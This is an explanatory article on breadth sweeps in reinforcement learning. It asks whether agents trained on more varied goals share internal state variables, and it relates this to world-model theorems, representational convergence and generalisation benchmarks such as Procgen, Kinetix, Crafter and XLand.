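# Varying the breadth of training tasks to test whether reinforcement-learning agents form shared state variables

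## What a breadth sweep is and what it is meant to decide

A breadth sweep is an experiment on artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Researchers train several agents separately, giving each one a more varied set of tasks than the last and keeping everything else the same. They then look inside the trained networks to find out whether an agent that can pursue many goals keeps one record of where things are that it uses for every goal, or has a separate routine for each goal, each with its own record.

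Interest in breadth sweeps comes partly from theory. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But the proof does not show how the network arranges that information, which a sweep can help investigate.

### One goal against hundreds

A simple gridworld might be a small grid of squares with a wall down the middle and a locked yellow door as the only way through. The agent, a yellow key and a blue box are on the left, and a green ball is on the right. The agent can step forward, turn, pick something up, put it down, or toggle the object in front of it. Toggling the door opens it if the agent holds the key. Gridworlds like this take little compute to run in bulk. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of them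 with roughly the same actions.

A reinforcement-learning agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, when it completes its task, but it is not told which moves are correct. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. A state variable is any quantity that describes the current condition of the environment, such as a key's position or whether a door is locked.

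A task here consists of a layout, rules for how the world changes, and a goal. Nikulin and colleagues make the same distinction between rules, which change the state of the grid, and goals, which only test whether a condition holds. *ARM-FM* (2025), which uses the same library, gives an example of each, the rule "keys open doors of the same color" and the goal "go to the blue box."

Suppose a researcher trains two agents. The narrow agent always has the same goal, to pick up the green ball. The broad agent has hundreds of goals, such as reaching the box, putting the key beside the ball, or fetching the ball and carrying it back through the door. It has to know which goal is current, so it receives a description of the goal along with its observations, which makes it a goal-conditioned agent. (Nikulin and colleagues hid goals and rules from the agents in their main experiments, but the library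 lets a researcher reveal them.) A program samples the goals from a few templates, which is called procedural generation. Nikulin and colleagues used ten colours and seven tile types, which give 70 kinds of object, so the template "put X next to Y" alone yields 2,415 goals in which X and Y are different kinds.

The narrow agent needs to track very little. It never needs the box's location, and once it has the key, it no longer needs the key's original location. If the layout never changed, it would not need to track anything, since a fixed sequence of button presses would earn the reward every time. Both agents should therefore get a new layout in every episode. Breadth can vary along several axes (goals, layouts, rules of change, appearance), but in this example the two agents differ only in breadth of goals.

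### Encoding, sharing and convergence

A sweep can test three different claims about the agents it produces, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Encoding: a state variable can be recovered from the agent's internal activations. The usual instrument is a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable (the key's position, for example) from the activations of an agent whose own weights no longer change.
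- Sharing: one agent uses the same internal encoding of the variable under different goals.
- Convergence: separately trained agents arrive at the same variables, or at the same geometry of activations.

An agent can encode a variable without sharing it across tasks. For example, the broad agent might store the key's position in one group of units when the goal is the ball, and in another group when the goal is to put the key beside the box. A probe trained and tested under the same goal will decode the position, but a probe trained under the ball goal will fail under the box goal, because the units it reads no longer encode the position.

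Sharing within each agent does not guarantee convergence between agents. Suppose two broad agents differ only in their training seed, the random number that fixes their initial weights and sampling. Each might use a single encoding of the key's position for every goal, but one might store the key's row and column on the grid while the other stores its distance and direction from the agent.

Two agents can converge on the same representation without either one sharing a state variable across goals. For example, both could keep a separate copy of the key's position for each goal and arrange the copies identically. A finding of convergence therefore doesn't show whether agents form shared state variables.

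Convergence is also the hardest of these ideas to define, because two representations can be the same at one level of description and different at another. Suppose two agents both store row and column, but one scales the row up tenfold. They store the same variables with different geometry. A probe can recover the position perfectly from either agent, but linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score from 0 to 1 for the similarity of two networks' activations on the same inputs, is only about 0.71 if rows and columns vary independently and equally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that, for some predictive models, theory determines the learned representation only up to an invertible linear map. Stretching one axis is such a map. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes that a rise in one similarity score does not imply convergence in every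 aspect of a representation.

Trained networks can be alike in some of these respects and differ in others. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of networks on common tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the activity varied greatly between architectures, but the dynamical skeleton (the resting points and the routes between them) often looked the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers, which predicted text and took no actions, on geometric questions about cities whose coordinates they never saw. Most of the models trained on a single kind of question encoded the coordinates in a form Park could read off, but the geometry differed from task to task and even between seeds on the same task.

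None of the three claims implies that the agent has a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. They reserve the term for an approximation of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and they distinguish it from a representation of the current state alone. An agent may encode that the door is locked without encoding any prediction of what toggling the door will do.

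### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that agents trained on many goals end up with common variables, because few internal descriptions work for all of the goals. The networks competent at 300 goals are a subset of those competent at the first ten. For example, a description of the room that serves only the ball goal is ruled out once another goal involves the box. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of this argument the multitask scaling hypothesis.

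How much this proves depends on which other explanations it rules out. A network with 300 separate routines, each holding its own copy of the key's position, is also competent at all 300 goals. Adding goals can't rule out this arrangement unless the copies exceed the network's capacity. If one copy takes ten units (an invented figure), 300 copies take 3,000 units, while a shared encoding takes ten. A network of 256 units would then have to share, but a network of 10,000 would not.

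Huh and colleagues fill the gap by arguing that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and they hypothesise that this tendency grows with size. The two expectations seem to differ mainly on the effect of size. If Huh and colleagues are right, larger networks should converge more, but if spare capacity is what permits separate routines, larger networks should share less. The evidence on size is weaker than it first looked. Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable, but the alignment reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) then showed that extra width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores. Most of the convergence on global measures disappeared after they corrected for this,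 though agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from a theorem that convergence can occur as long as the tasks together span the space of the underlying variables. Five hundred goals that all concern the ball give the agent no incentive to represent the box, so the number of goals alone is a poor measure of breadth.

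The other expectation is that a large network will store many separate routines, or encode the same facts differently in every run. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and one trained by ordinary gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the internal representations looked nothing alike. The network trained by gradient descent stored information about a single concept in disconnected, redundant pieces, which Kumar and colleagues liken to a program full of copy-pasted logic. But each network had only one picture to draw, and they expect this disorder to be most likely when training has a single fixed objective. Their result therefore comes from the narrowest end of a sweep, and we don't yet know whether the disorder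 would persist with hundreds of goals.

Differences between runs appear even in arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock face. Small changes to the initial weights or training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data, and some networks ran several in parallel. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found similar variation across seeds and took it as evidence against "strong" universality, the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all similarly trained models. The weaker claim that common principles underlie the seemingly different circuits gained some support when *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) described them as forms of a single, more abstract algorithm. So part of this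 dispute is again about how abstractly to describe the circuits.

Some evidence about separate routines inside one network comes from *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), which describes a network of 256 units that learned 11 cognitive tasks to better than 95% accuracy. For one pair of tasks, 74% of the units were specialised for one task or the other when the activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) was softplus, but only 30% were when it was tanh, another common choice. A count of specialised units is only indirect evidence about sharing, since a variable can be spread over many units, but such a large difference from one engineering choice is a good reason to hold the architecture fixed in a sweep. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous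 Underwater Navigation* (2026) identifies distinct subnetworks for steering to a crab and steering to a shell, and its review of earlier work found no study of the internal structure of networks of this kind.

### Why a series of breadths

Suppose the narrow agent keeps only the information the ball requires, while an agent trained on 500 goals has one shared encoding of the key. This comparison would show that breadth can matter, but not whether the change was gradual or sudden, whether 20 goals would have done as well as 500, or whether sharing peaked at 100 goals and then declined. Existing sweeps have found all of these patterns, though most measured performance rather than internal variables.

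The clearest threshold comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from a few examples, and varied the number of distinct relationships, or tasks, in training. Models trained on few tasks behaved as though no others existed and did badly on new ones. This changed between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) training tasks. Below that point, more training data per task pulled a model towards the tasks it had already seen, while above it more data improved performance on new tasks. A comparison of 16 tasks with 64 would have missed the change. More layers or wider embeddings raised the threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. We would expect this if spare capacity lets a network keep storing tasks individually, but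 the experiment examined predictions, not internal encodings.

The threshold depends on training length as well as the task set. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) varied both training length and task diversity. At intermediate diversity, their models first behaved as if they had learned the general solution, then switched to memorising with further training. Two sweeps that stop training at different points could therefore give different thresholds.

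The effect of adding tasks can also level off. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of valid interpretations of a network's internals fell as gates were added, up to four gates, with no significant change after that. In Park's city models, similarity between models with no task in common rose from one task to two and then levelled off near a CKA of 0.85 in the later layers. On the first expectation, a plateau would suggest that the goals so far already require all the variables there are. It could equally mean that the measure can't detect further change.

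Comparing only two levels of breadth works worst when the effect of breadth reverses. Whether breadth helps or harms can depend on which tasks one scores. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ten sets of gridworld tasks in sequence, and varied the number of layouts and of task structures in each set together. Success on the tenth set fell from 0.94 with 16 of each, through 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83, to 0.81 with 256. But the agents at 256 kept improving on the first set long after they had stopped training on it, from 0.77 to 0.93. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar split in a simulated warehouse, where adding training tasks lowered performance on those tasks and raised it on unseen ones.

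Intermediate breadths also need several seeds each. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) repeated its training runs near 6,000 tasks, where general solutions began to appear, and almost every run either memorised or generalised. If sharing behaves the same way, averaging five runs that share with five that don't will give an intermediate score that matches none of the ten runs.

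## What the world-model theorems predict

The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, guarantees only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that always did the same thing would meet this condition, so the theorem is weaker than the common reading that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned how the environment's variables affect one another. Richens and colleagues published their theorem about agents that cope with many goals a year later. A breadth sweep can vary the environment, the goals, or both, so its design depends on the details of each theorem.

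### Coping with a changed environment

In the 2024 theorem, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and a utility function scores the result. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable.

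An intervention changes how a variable gets its value. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which transform a variable without reference to any other, such as fixing a door open or moving an object two squares to the right. They also use mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another otherwise. The agent learns which intervention has occurred but is not retrained.

If the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. If the regret is small but nonzero, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing from it.

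The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose a switch affects a door, and the agent bets on whether the door is open, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A researcher who sees only the bets wants to know how often the door is open when she forces the switch on. The true figure is 80%, so the agent bets on "open". She then forces the switch on and leaves the door alone with probability q, and otherwise forces the switch on and the door shut. The door is now open with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent bets on "open" only when 0.8q is above 0.5, which means q is above 0.625. She finds this threshold by trying different values of q, and divides 0.5 by it to get the 80%.

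She then repeats the exercise with the switch off. If the door is open only 20% of the time, the switch must influence the door, and because the network has no cycles, the door can't influence the switch. The general proof works backwards from the utility along each chain of causes in the same way.

The result rests on some assumptions:

- The best policy must depend on the environment. If one policy were best under every distribution, the agent would have no reason to learn anything.
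- The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility. The bet above doesn't move the door.

The last assumption rules out most reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions change the world. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it, since it mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, then proved a version of the theorem for tasks in which actions affect the environment. Without that extension, the 2024 theorem would have little direct bearing on agents in gridworlds.

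Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies under any of these changes and for any utility function over the same variables. So an agent that copes with enough changes while pursuing one goal has, in principle, the information it needs for other goals, as long as they concern the variables causally upstream of the first goal.

### Coping with many goals

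The 2025 theorem does cover sequences of actions. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition function stays constant over time. The agent must see the full state, have at least two actions, and always make the same choice given the same history and goal.

A locked-door gridworld can easily violate this last condition. If the door stays unlocked once the key has opened it, the agent can never return to a state where the door is locked. The agent also cannot change the layout of the walls, so when every episode has a new layout, the theorem applies to each layout separately.

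A simple goal requires the agent to reach any of a given set of states or state-action pairs, either immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, of which the agent needs to complete only one, and its depth is that of the longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues then define a bounded goal-conditioned agent by two numbers, a maximum depth n and a maximum failure rate δ. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.04, an agent must succeed at least 48% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves half the time. The definition constrains only the agent's competence, not its architecture or training.

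Theorem 1 is that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability. If P is the true probability of reaching a given next state from a given state and action, and P̂ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Some worked values give a sense of scale.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
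| 0.5 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 471 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0 or 1 | any above 1 | any below 1 | 0 |

Quadrupling the depth halves the error. Depth can also compensate for poor performance, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have a good model if it does so at depth 471.

The guarantee is weak for rare transitions. When P is 0.01 and the depth is 50, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the transition's probability. An estimate of zero would satisfy this bound, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen. Guaranteeing an error within a tenth of P would require a depth of about 20,600.

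### Reading a probability from a series of choices

The proof of Theorem 1 also involves finding a tipping point, this time by varying the goal. Suppose a closed door opens 70% of the time when toggled and otherwise jams. A researcher asks the agent to choose between turning left and turning right, and then to toggle the door ten times, closing it between attempts. An agent that turned left succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and one that turned right succeeds if it opens more than k times.

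Since the two sequences begin differently, the agent's first move shows which one it is attempting. The door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so an optimal agent turns right for every k up to six and left from seven onwards. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that the door opens.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option when the two are close enough. Here it could switch anywhere from six to eight, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts narrow that range. Each attempt adds two sub-goals (toggle the closed door, then get the required outcome) and the opening move adds one, so a goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21.

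The proof uses only the agent's first moves, so a researcher never needs to watch the agent carry out the rest of the plan.

### Goals that ask only for the next step

At depth 1 the bound is useless because its denominator is zero. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues added Theorem 2 for myopic agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after the first action. They showed that even a perfectly optimal myopic agent need not have a world model.

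To see why, suppose the goal is to have the door open at the next step, and the agent toggles it. The choice implies that no other action is more likely to achieve the goal, but the chance of success could be 90% or 10%. The proof uses the extreme case, an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices place no bounds on those probabilities.

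Theorem 2 doesn't cover goals without a time limit, which are the usual goals in gridworlds. The 2,415 "put X next to Y" goals that Nikulin and colleagues' template can generate all have depth 1, because depth is the number of sub-goals in a goal, not the number of steps needed to achieve it. If every arrangement of the room is reachable from every other, an agent that acts at random will eventually put any X next to any Y, so without a time limit it is optimal for all 2,415 goals.

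Random wandering will also eventually complete longer tasks, such as "fetch the ball, then carry it through the door," which has depth 2. The goals in the proof are different because they require some outcomes at the next step. If the door jams when the sequence requires it to open, the agent can't try again.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Theorem 1 applies to agents that choose actions deterministically and observe their surroundings fully. Many reinforcement-learning agents instead choose actions at random from a learned distribution, and many see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

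For randomised agents, the estimate is based on which opening move the agent is more likely to make. This method requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flipped a fair coin on every either-or goal would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would carry no information about the environment. The bound is also looser. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.04 and a depth of 51, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The looser bound still shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of depth.

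The extension to hidden states is harder to interpret. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals only require the agent to get its first move right. After that, it can do as well as possible by acting at random, since it will eventually return to the right state and take the right action. To choose the first move, the agent needs the transition probability but no record of its current situation.

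The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state, so an agent could achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because random wandering would no longer be optimal. Reinforcement learning usually does reward speed, through discounting or a limit on episode length, so this extension may not apply to ordinary agents.

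Cifuentes's third result may be the most useful for an experiment. The either-or goals in the original proof are too long for any practical agent to receive in full. With ten attempts, the two options together contain 1,024 possible sequences of opening and jamming, and with 25 attempts, over 33 million. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to log n/n.

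These smaller goals make the agent choose between streaks of outcomes. For the door that opens 70% of the time, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and a single jam has a 30% chance, so an optimal agent chooses the three openings. Four openings in a row have only a 24% chance, so against four it chooses the jam. These two choices alone show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. Richens and colleagues had used a similar comparison in their experiment, with a weaker guarantee on the error.

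### Which kinds of breadth should matter

The bound in Theorem 1 depends on the depth of the goals but not on their number. Going from ten "put X next to Y" goals to 2,415 may well change what an agent learns, but Theorem 1 does not imply that it will. A sweep meant to test the theorem should vary depth separately from number, and should include either-or goals that can fail irreversibly.

The environment should also include some randomness. In a gridworld where the right key always opens the door, every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the bound is zero as soon as it applies. Increasing the depth from 5 to 50 would then produce no predicted improvement. If the door sometimes jams, or the agent sometimes slips on the floor, the bound can tighten as depth increases.

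Theorem 1 assumes competence at every composite goal up to a given depth, but its proof needs far fewer goals. It uses one goal for each value of k, so 25 attempts need about 25 goals for each transition. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so the total is about 50,000 goals. A binary search for each tipping point would cut this to around 10,000.

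Even these numbers are small for a gridworld. If the agent can face four ways, and the agent, a key and a ball occupy different squares on a 20-square grid, there are 27,360 states without any doors. A researcher would have to check a sample of transitions, preferably ones that matter for the goals.

Varying the environment should require an agent to learn some causal relations that it could ignore if only the goals varied. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that change in the same time step. Suppose that pulling a lever has an even chance of lighting a lamp and opening a door together, and otherwise leaves the lamp off and the door shut. The lamp might trigger the door, or the door might trigger the lamp. The transition function is the same either way, so the best policy for every goal is also the same, and adding goals would never require the agent to know which is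 right.

Now suppose someone fixes the lamp on. The door is then always open if the lamp triggers it, but if the door triggers the lamp, the lever still works only half the time. An agent that responds well to this change without retraining must have learned which one triggers the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The example assumes that the agent cannot operate the lamp directly. If it could, the difference would show up in the transition function, and new goals could expose it.

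But varying the environment also has a limit, because the 2024 theorem guarantees recovery only of variables that affect the utility. If the goal is always to pick up the green ball, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the blue box's location can be recovered (unless the box can get in the way), however much the researcher changes the room. The researcher could separate the effects of the two kinds of breadth by comparing agents trained on many goals under fixed rules, one goal under changing rules, and many goals under changing rules.

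New layouts slightly complicate the comparison. Richens and Everitt count moving an object as a local intervention, so an agent that gets a new layout in every episode has already experienced one kind of environmental change, even if it has only one goal. But moving the key doesn't break or reverse the link between the key and the door, so varying the causal structure requires changing the environment's rules.

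### The variables come from outside the theorems

Both theorems assume that the researcher already has a partial description of the environment. In the simplified 2024 proof, she knows the variables and the utility function, and uses the agent's decisions to find the arrows between variables and the probabilities. In the 2025 theorem, she knows the set of states. Neither proof shows how to discover that an environment consists of, for example, a key, a door and a ball.

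The 2025 theorem doesn't require states to have parts. It would still hold if every arrangement of the room were identified only by an arbitrary serial number. One agent might represent the key by its row and column, while another might treat each of the 27,360 arrangements as a separate item. If both agents made the same choices, the theorem would recover the same transition function from each.

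Richens and colleagues argue that the network's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the activations taken together, across all the goals that a researcher might present. But the proof builds its estimate of the model from many separate responses, so it doesn't show that any one pattern of activity contains the model, or that the model takes a form that a simple probe could read.

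In the extreme case, an agent could be a giant table with an entry for each history and goal. For the jamming door, the entries specify a right turn when k is six and a left turn when k is seven. These entries contain the information that the door opens about 70% of the time, so they count towards a world model in the theorem's sense. Yet nothing inside the agent stands for the door or for the probability. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

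A real network is too small to hold such a table, so it may still share state variables across tasks. But the theorems don't include a network's size or how it learns.

### What a sweep could confirm

The theorems have been proved, so no experiment can refute them for agents that meet their conditions. If a researcher measured a failure rate of 0.04 at depth 50 and then found an error of 0.3 in an estimate based on the agent's choices, the likely explanation would be that some goals had a much higher failure rate than her sample suggested, or that the environment violated one of the assumptions.

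A sweep can test whether training on more varied tasks produces agents that meet the theorems' conditions, or come close enough. The theorems assume competence and don't address how an agent acquires it. An agent might train on thousands of goals and still fail at depth 5, or train on a few dozen and generalise to depth 50. So a researcher should measure the failure rate at each depth, on goals inside and outside the training set, rather than infer it from the number of training goals. She can also check whether the recovered transition function becomes more accurate as depth increases, including for agents that fall short of the formal conditions. Richens and colleagues found that it did in a small 20-state environment, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

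Neither theorem predicts that agents will form shared state variables, because both depend only on the agents' choices, and separate routines can produce the same choices as a shared record. If a sweep found agents that were excellent at deep goals but kept a separate record of the key for each goal, this would count against the expectation that breadth leads to sharing, but not against either theorem.

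A positive finding would not test the theorems either, because a shared encoding of the key's position is not by itself a world model. To connect the finding to the theorems, a researcher would also have to recover the transition function and check whether agents with more accurate models share more variables.

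## The environments, what can be varied in each, and how performance responded

Environments for studying generalisation differ in which aspects of the tasks a researcher can vary. In some, every task has the same goal and only the layout changes, so researchers can't use them to test whether an agent uses one encoding for many goals. Others change goals, layouts and rules together, which makes it hard to tell which change had an effect.

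Most sweeps in these environments measure how well agents do on tasks outside the training set. Success rates don't show what a network encodes, but researchers still need them, because an agent that fails at most of its goals has earned little reward for tracking the variables those goals involve.

### Many levels with the same goal

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates each game's levels, which differ in layout but have the same goal and rules. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding saws, enemies and chasms. In Heist, it has to reach a gem behind coloured locks, using keys scattered around a maze.

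Training on more levels therefore widens the range of layouts but not the range of goals. It usually widens the range of appearances too, since the program also picks the backgrounds and the images for the objects. A few games vary slightly more than this. In Plunder, a picture in the corner of the screen shows which colour of ship to destroy, and in Bossfight, the boss's health and attack pattern change from level to level.

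Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on the full range of levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

Every agent trained for 200 million steps, regardless of how many levels were in its training set. An agent with 100 levels had about two million steps on each, while an agent with 100,000 levels had about 2,000. The curves therefore show the combined effect of more levels and less training on each.

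An agent can also do well on new levels without tracking every object in them. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that runs right and avoids the obstacles will reach the coin without encoding where it is. Adding levels doesn't change this unless the researcher also moves the coin.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on when it succeeded, and went back to the start when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, so their scores rose. But when Cobbe and colleagues tested them on random sequences of levels, they found the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is a good reason to give even the narrowest agent in a sweep a new layout in every episode.

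Training on a single level can also fail completely. In eight of the games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level on which random play almost never earns a reward, and agents trained on that level alone scored zero after 200 million steps. A larger set includes some levels that an agent can solve early in training, and what it learns on them can help with harder levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this explains why, in many games, scores on the training levels themselves improved as the set grew past a certain size.

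Training scores can also fall as the number of training tasks grows, as they did in the simulated warehouse of *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The paper attributes this to a model too small for so many complex tasks. Across all the paper's environments, performance tended to level off after a certain number of training tasks.

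*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Skippers, agents that plan by generating intermediate checkpoints, after training on different numbers of tasks, with 20 seeds for each number. Skippers consistently generalised better as the number of tasks grew. With only one training task, they did badly even on that task, probably because they couldn't learn to separate its general context from other information. Agents trained on few tasks may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to shared state variables if their method needs variety.

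On Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better, and the smallest one that Cobbe and colleagues tried almost completely failed to train. A test of whether a small network is forced to share variables would therefore need a network that is still large enough to play the game.

A full Procgen run takes about 24 hours on one GPU, and an easier setting takes about three. Training on six training-set sizes with four seeds each would need about 576 GPU-hours for one game, or 72 at the easier setting. The agent sees only a 64-by-64 image, so researchers have to get the true positions of objects from inside the game's program. Interpretability researchers have still found readable features in CoinRun agents.

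### Generated physics puzzles

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the goal fixed, but its levels are more varied than Procgen's. A program builds each level from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent has to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red. These parts can make up a walking robot, a grasping arm or a pinball table. The physics stays the same across levels, but the agent controls different machines, so the same motor command can have very different results.

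Probe labels are easy to get in Kinetix because the agent's usual observation lists every object's position, rotation and velocity. But this means the agent can copy a position from its input instead of computing it, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that training produced the encoding.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents on generated levels for 5 billion steps and tested them on new levels designed by hand. The agents solved most of the small levels and fewer of the medium ones, and they improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. After this general training, agents also learned difficult levels much faster than agents that started from scratch, which made no progress on some levels that the pretrained agents solved.

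These results show transfer from a single broad training distribution. In 2026, Seth and colleagues varied the breadth by training agents on ten sets of Kinetix levels in sequence, with between 1 and 65,536 levels in each set. At intermediate breadth, agents kept improving from one set to the next, but at 65,536 levels per set, their success on new sets levelled off. After moving on from the first set, agents with 65,536 levels per set still got better at it, while those with 1 or 256 got worse. This matches the split that Seth and colleagues found in their gridworld.

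Each of the three seeds gave the network different starting weights and drew different levels, so differences between runs combine the effects of both.

### Turning achievements into goals

Crafter, which Danijar Hafner released in 2021, resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights zombies, and has to eat, drink and sleep. Each episode has a newly generated landscape, but the rules and the list of 22 achievements stay the same. The agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode.

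Craftax, released in 2024, contains a much faster version of Crafter and a longer game with more achievements. Its developers reported that training for a billion steps on the faster version took less than an hour on one GPU. The simulator stores the map, the creatures and the agent's inventory, so a researcher can read the true state directly.

In the standard game, every agent has the same list of achievements, so the breadth of goals doesn't vary. A researcher can vary it by rewarding only a subset of achievements in each episode and telling the agent which ones count, for example with a row of 22 ones and zeros. A narrow agent would get the same subset every episode, while a broad agent would get one of hundreds. There are 4,194,303 possible non-empty subsets.

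The trouble is that some achievements depend on others. To collect a diamond, the agent must complete this chain in order:

1. Collect wood.
2. Place a table.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe.
4. Collect stone.
5. Make a stone pickaxe.
6. Collect iron.
7. Make an iron pickaxe.
8. Collect the diamond.

The iron pickaxe also requires coal and a furnace, so the diamond has nine prerequisites in total. Drinking water has none.

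Adding achievements at random raises the difficulty of the training tasks as well as their breadth. Suppose the narrow agent gets rewards only for drinking, sleeping and eating a cow, while the broad agent can get them for any of the 22 achievements. If only the broad agent encodes the position of nearby iron, that could be because it has more goals or because some of its goals are harder.

The number of goals can also understate how much an agent has to track. An agent rewarded only for collecting a diamond has one goal, but it still has to find wood, stone, coal and iron. It therefore needs to track roughly the same things as an agent with ten goals, one for each achievement along the way. The agent with one goal is much less likely to succeed, because it gets no reward until it collects the diamond.

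Using achievements at the same depth should keep the difficulty of different training sets similar. Four achievements become possible soon after the agent collects stone: making a stone pickaxe, making a stone sword, placing a furnace and placing a stone. A researcher could train one agent on a single achievement from this group and another on all four, though the group has only 15 non-empty subsets. Each sword also has the same prerequisites as the pickaxe of the same material, so she can swap one for the other without making the goal deeper.

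Crafter also has some of the randomness needed to test the theorem about many goals. For example, collecting a sapling from grass succeeds only about 10% of the time.

### Goals that combine several conditions

In XLand, a program generates the goals as well as the layouts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced this three-dimensional world of ramps, movable objects and other players. The program builds goals from predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the current state, such as "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid" or "the agent is holding the black cube."

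A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of predicates that must all be true. For example, an agent might get a reward for holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or for seeing an opponent who isn't holding anything. With about 200 predicates, and three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10^18 distinct goals.

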